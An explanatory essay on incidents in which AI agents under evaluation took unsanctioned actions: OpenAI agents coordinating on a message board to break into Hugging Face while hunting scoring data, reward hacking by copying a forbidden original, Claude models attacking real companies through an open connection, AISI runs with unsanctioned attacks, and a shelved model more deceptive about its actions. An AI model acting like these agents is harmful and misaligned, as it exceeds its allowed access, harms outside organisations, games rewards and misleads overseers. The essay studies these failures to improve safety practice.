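Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Better engineering and a greater willingness to stop could have prevented the attack at several points. By 27 June, for example, staff had identified the right test.

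### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals.

Impossible tasks mattered a great deal. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. A test designer can remove impossible tasks or give agents an acceptable way to stop.

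But OpenAI also found a problem in training. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it, and earned a high reward. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Fixing the July test would not have removed that behavior.

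METR's investigators found that, in a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, about 60% were mainly looking for information about the scoring and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. Most agents already had the correct flag, but their reasoning shows that they expected a checker to reject it if they had obtained it in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such checker, so they could have submitted their flags for full marks without the attack. Hiding the solutions better would probably not have stopped the attack.

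In their reasoning, many agents acknowledged that Hugging Face was outside the task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that alerted one.

A few agents refused to take part, though they had read the same board. Neither the model nor the environment fully determines what a single agent will do, so claims about the safety of either have to be about how often agents act unsafely.

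METR's investigation had limits. The team spent six days on site, and OpenAI set the period it could examine and could redact non-public information. The material was far too much for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis and could not rule out that a model involved in the attack had misled them.

They also did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so that part of the explanation comes from OpenAI alone. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour. METR's review of an OpenAI training run, agreed in November, could provide some of the missing evidence.

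### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. An outside company, Irregular, had provided the test environments. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left them connected.

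Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate is a poor measure of how well the models behave because many runs may never have come across a real target. The six runs involved three models, which responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and in four runs reached credentials and several hundred rows of data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
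| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models could reach real companies because the connection was open, and they first treated those companies as part of the exercise because of the false instruction. Neither cause fully explains why Opus 4.7 continued in all four runs after recognising that the company was real. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

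Mythos 5 is a harder case. It wrote in its reasoning that publishing the software on the real internet would be wrong, but then took the systems' date, 2026, as evidence that the environment was staged. The false instruction made this mistake more likely, but the model had enough information to doubt the instruction. Anthropic says the model's conduct fell short of ideal whatever it believed about its environment.

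The newest of the three models was the only one to stop, which makes Anthropic cautiously optimistic. But Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison. Each model faced a different scenario with different clues, so the newest may have had the easiest decision.

A closed connection would have prevented all three incidents, whichever model was in the test. The Hugging Face case is less simple, because OpenAI had tried to close off its test and the agents found flaws nobody knew about. An environment that can contain one model may not contain a more capable one, so whether an environment is "faulty" depends partly on the model inside it.

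### Seventeen actions against two

Misconfiguration cannot explain what happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gives models open internet access and disables some safety filters to find out what the models can do and whether people could misuse them.

AISI ran one cyber evaluation 122 times across several models. An agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs, according to AISI's statement in Cyber Daily. AISI counted 19 such actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 to Claude Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to the technical paper quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

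These figures don't show that Mythos 5 is more likely to misbehave, because a comparison also needs the number of runs each model had. Suppose Mythos 5 had 102 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol had 12, and other models had the remaining eight. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would each have averaged one unsanctioned action for every six runs. If they had 50 runs each, Mythos 5's average would have been 8.5 times GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some runs also contained several unsanctioned actions, so a single unusual run could greatly affect the totals.

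The environment still contributed. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI identified five possible factors, including the disabled safeguards, the internet access and the lack of explicit instructions about what the agents must not do online. Clearer instructions would have been an easy precaution. But according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI had deliberately accepted the disabled safeguards and internet access, and was still surprised by how severe the behaviour was.

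### Two models in one simulation

AISI reported a more useful comparison in September. In 29.2% of simulated runs, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target relies on, and the targets here were outside the scope of the task.

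If the system is held fixed, a difference in results can be attributed to the models, provided that it is too large to be chance. If each model had 48 runs, for example, the percentages would correspond to 14 and three completed attacks. If the models were equally likely to complete an attack, a gap that large would occur less than once in 100 such tests.

The comparison does not show whether the models differ in their inclination to break the rules or in their ability to complete an attack. Astra is a more capable attacker, so it may simply finish attacks that GPT-5.6 Sol starts but cannot complete. Suppose both models start an attack in 35% of runs, and Astra succeeds in 83% of its attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 18%. Astra would then complete an attack in about 29% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 6%, very close to AISI's results, even though both were equally inclined to break the rules.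 To tell the two explanations apart, testers need to count attempts as well as completed attacks.

The reason matters a great deal to a developer, though it makes little difference to an organisation under attack. If Astra attempts more attacks, its training has made it less likely to stay within its task. If it only succeeds more often, its training has been no less effective, but each failure to stay within its task has become more dangerous.

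AISI had also disabled OpenAI's cyber classifiers, so the 29.2% figure does not estimate how often Astra would do this for an ordinary customer. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested its safeguards by keeping the models the same and changing the system around them. In these preliminary experiments, running the models with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

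The hundredfold reduction is much larger than the roughly 4.6-fold difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. This seems to show that the system matters far more than the model, though the figures come from different tests and OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards. Part of the reduction also depends on earlier work on the model, because instructions work only if a model has learned to follow them.

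A better model and a better system can also multiply each other's benefits. If production safeguards cut both of AISI's rates a hundredfold, 100,000 runs would still produce 292 attacks by Astra and 63 by GPT-5.6 Sol. At Hugging Face, a single agent's discovery helped hundreds of others.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI shelved the model after tests showed that it tended to exceed its authority and was more deceptive about its actions.

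If safety belongs to systems, OpenAI could perhaps have released the model with tighter controls. One difficulty is that people often rely on an agent's own account of its work. For example, a hospital's agent might say it has only read a patient's record when it has also changed the dose. The hospital could keep a separate log that the agent cannot edit, but staff would have to check every action against it, which would remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

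OpenAI's decision to stop the release shows that a developer can use tests of a model's behaviour to keep it from reaching customers. The decision is weaker evidence that the model would have caused serious harm, because OpenAI also expected users to dislike it.

### Closing the door or changing the model

The best argument for system engineering is that each real break-in required access the agents did not need. Closing a connection protects against every model in the test, including one whose dangerous habits nobody has discovered, while retraining improves a particular model and may miss the next problem. The Hugging Face incident also lasted as long as it did because staff restarted the test and then did not notice the attack for days.

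The best argument for work on models is that useful agents need access to the outside world. A company can disconnect a cyber test from the internet, but an agent that books flights has to reach airlines' systems. Such an agent must recognise which systems it may use and stop when a task would take it beyond them. Anthropic's research model eventually did this, but Opus 4.7 didn't.

For internal tests, the incidents support the system argument, because isolation and quick intervention could have prevented most of the damage regardless of the model. A model's behaviour matters more when agents work with real accounts and data, because designers cannot simply remove that access. OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face intrusion was a failure of alignment as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026).

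### Classifying the Hugging Face attack

The attack fits several types of risk. In the MIT AI Risk Repository, it could go under cyberattacks, AI pursuing its own goals, or multi-agent risks. The repository lists cyberattacks under malicious actors, but no person intended this attack. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, it could count as either a rogue AI incident or an organisational accident.

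A single label can leave out part of the cause. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes the Anthropic breaches to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. That explanation covers the open connection but omits Opus 4.7's failure to stop.

At OpenAI, how staff classified the problem affected their response. On 5 July, they treated it as a security breach and closed the flaws they knew about, but the agents still tended to communicate and look for ways out. OpenAI now says that such behaviours "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and plans to specify which teams must respond.

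Classifying the attack by severity raises a different problem. Its actual consequences were serious for Hugging Face but far from catastrophic. No injuries were reported, and no reported damage comes near California's threshold for catastrophic risk.

The attack looks much worse as a sign of what later agents could do. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators warns in a personal post for the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one people get. A severity rating based on what later agents could do is partly a forecast about future models, so an incident record should give actual and potential severity separately.

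Neither rating would have helped much in May, because the first note on the message board asked other agents for a missing file, which hardly anyone would have considered severe. A rule requiring staff to report any unauthorised communication between agents would have caught the note, because it depends on the type of behaviour rather than the damage so far. OpenAI is now developing rules of this kind, with a list of behaviours that staff must escalate and a response for each level of severity.
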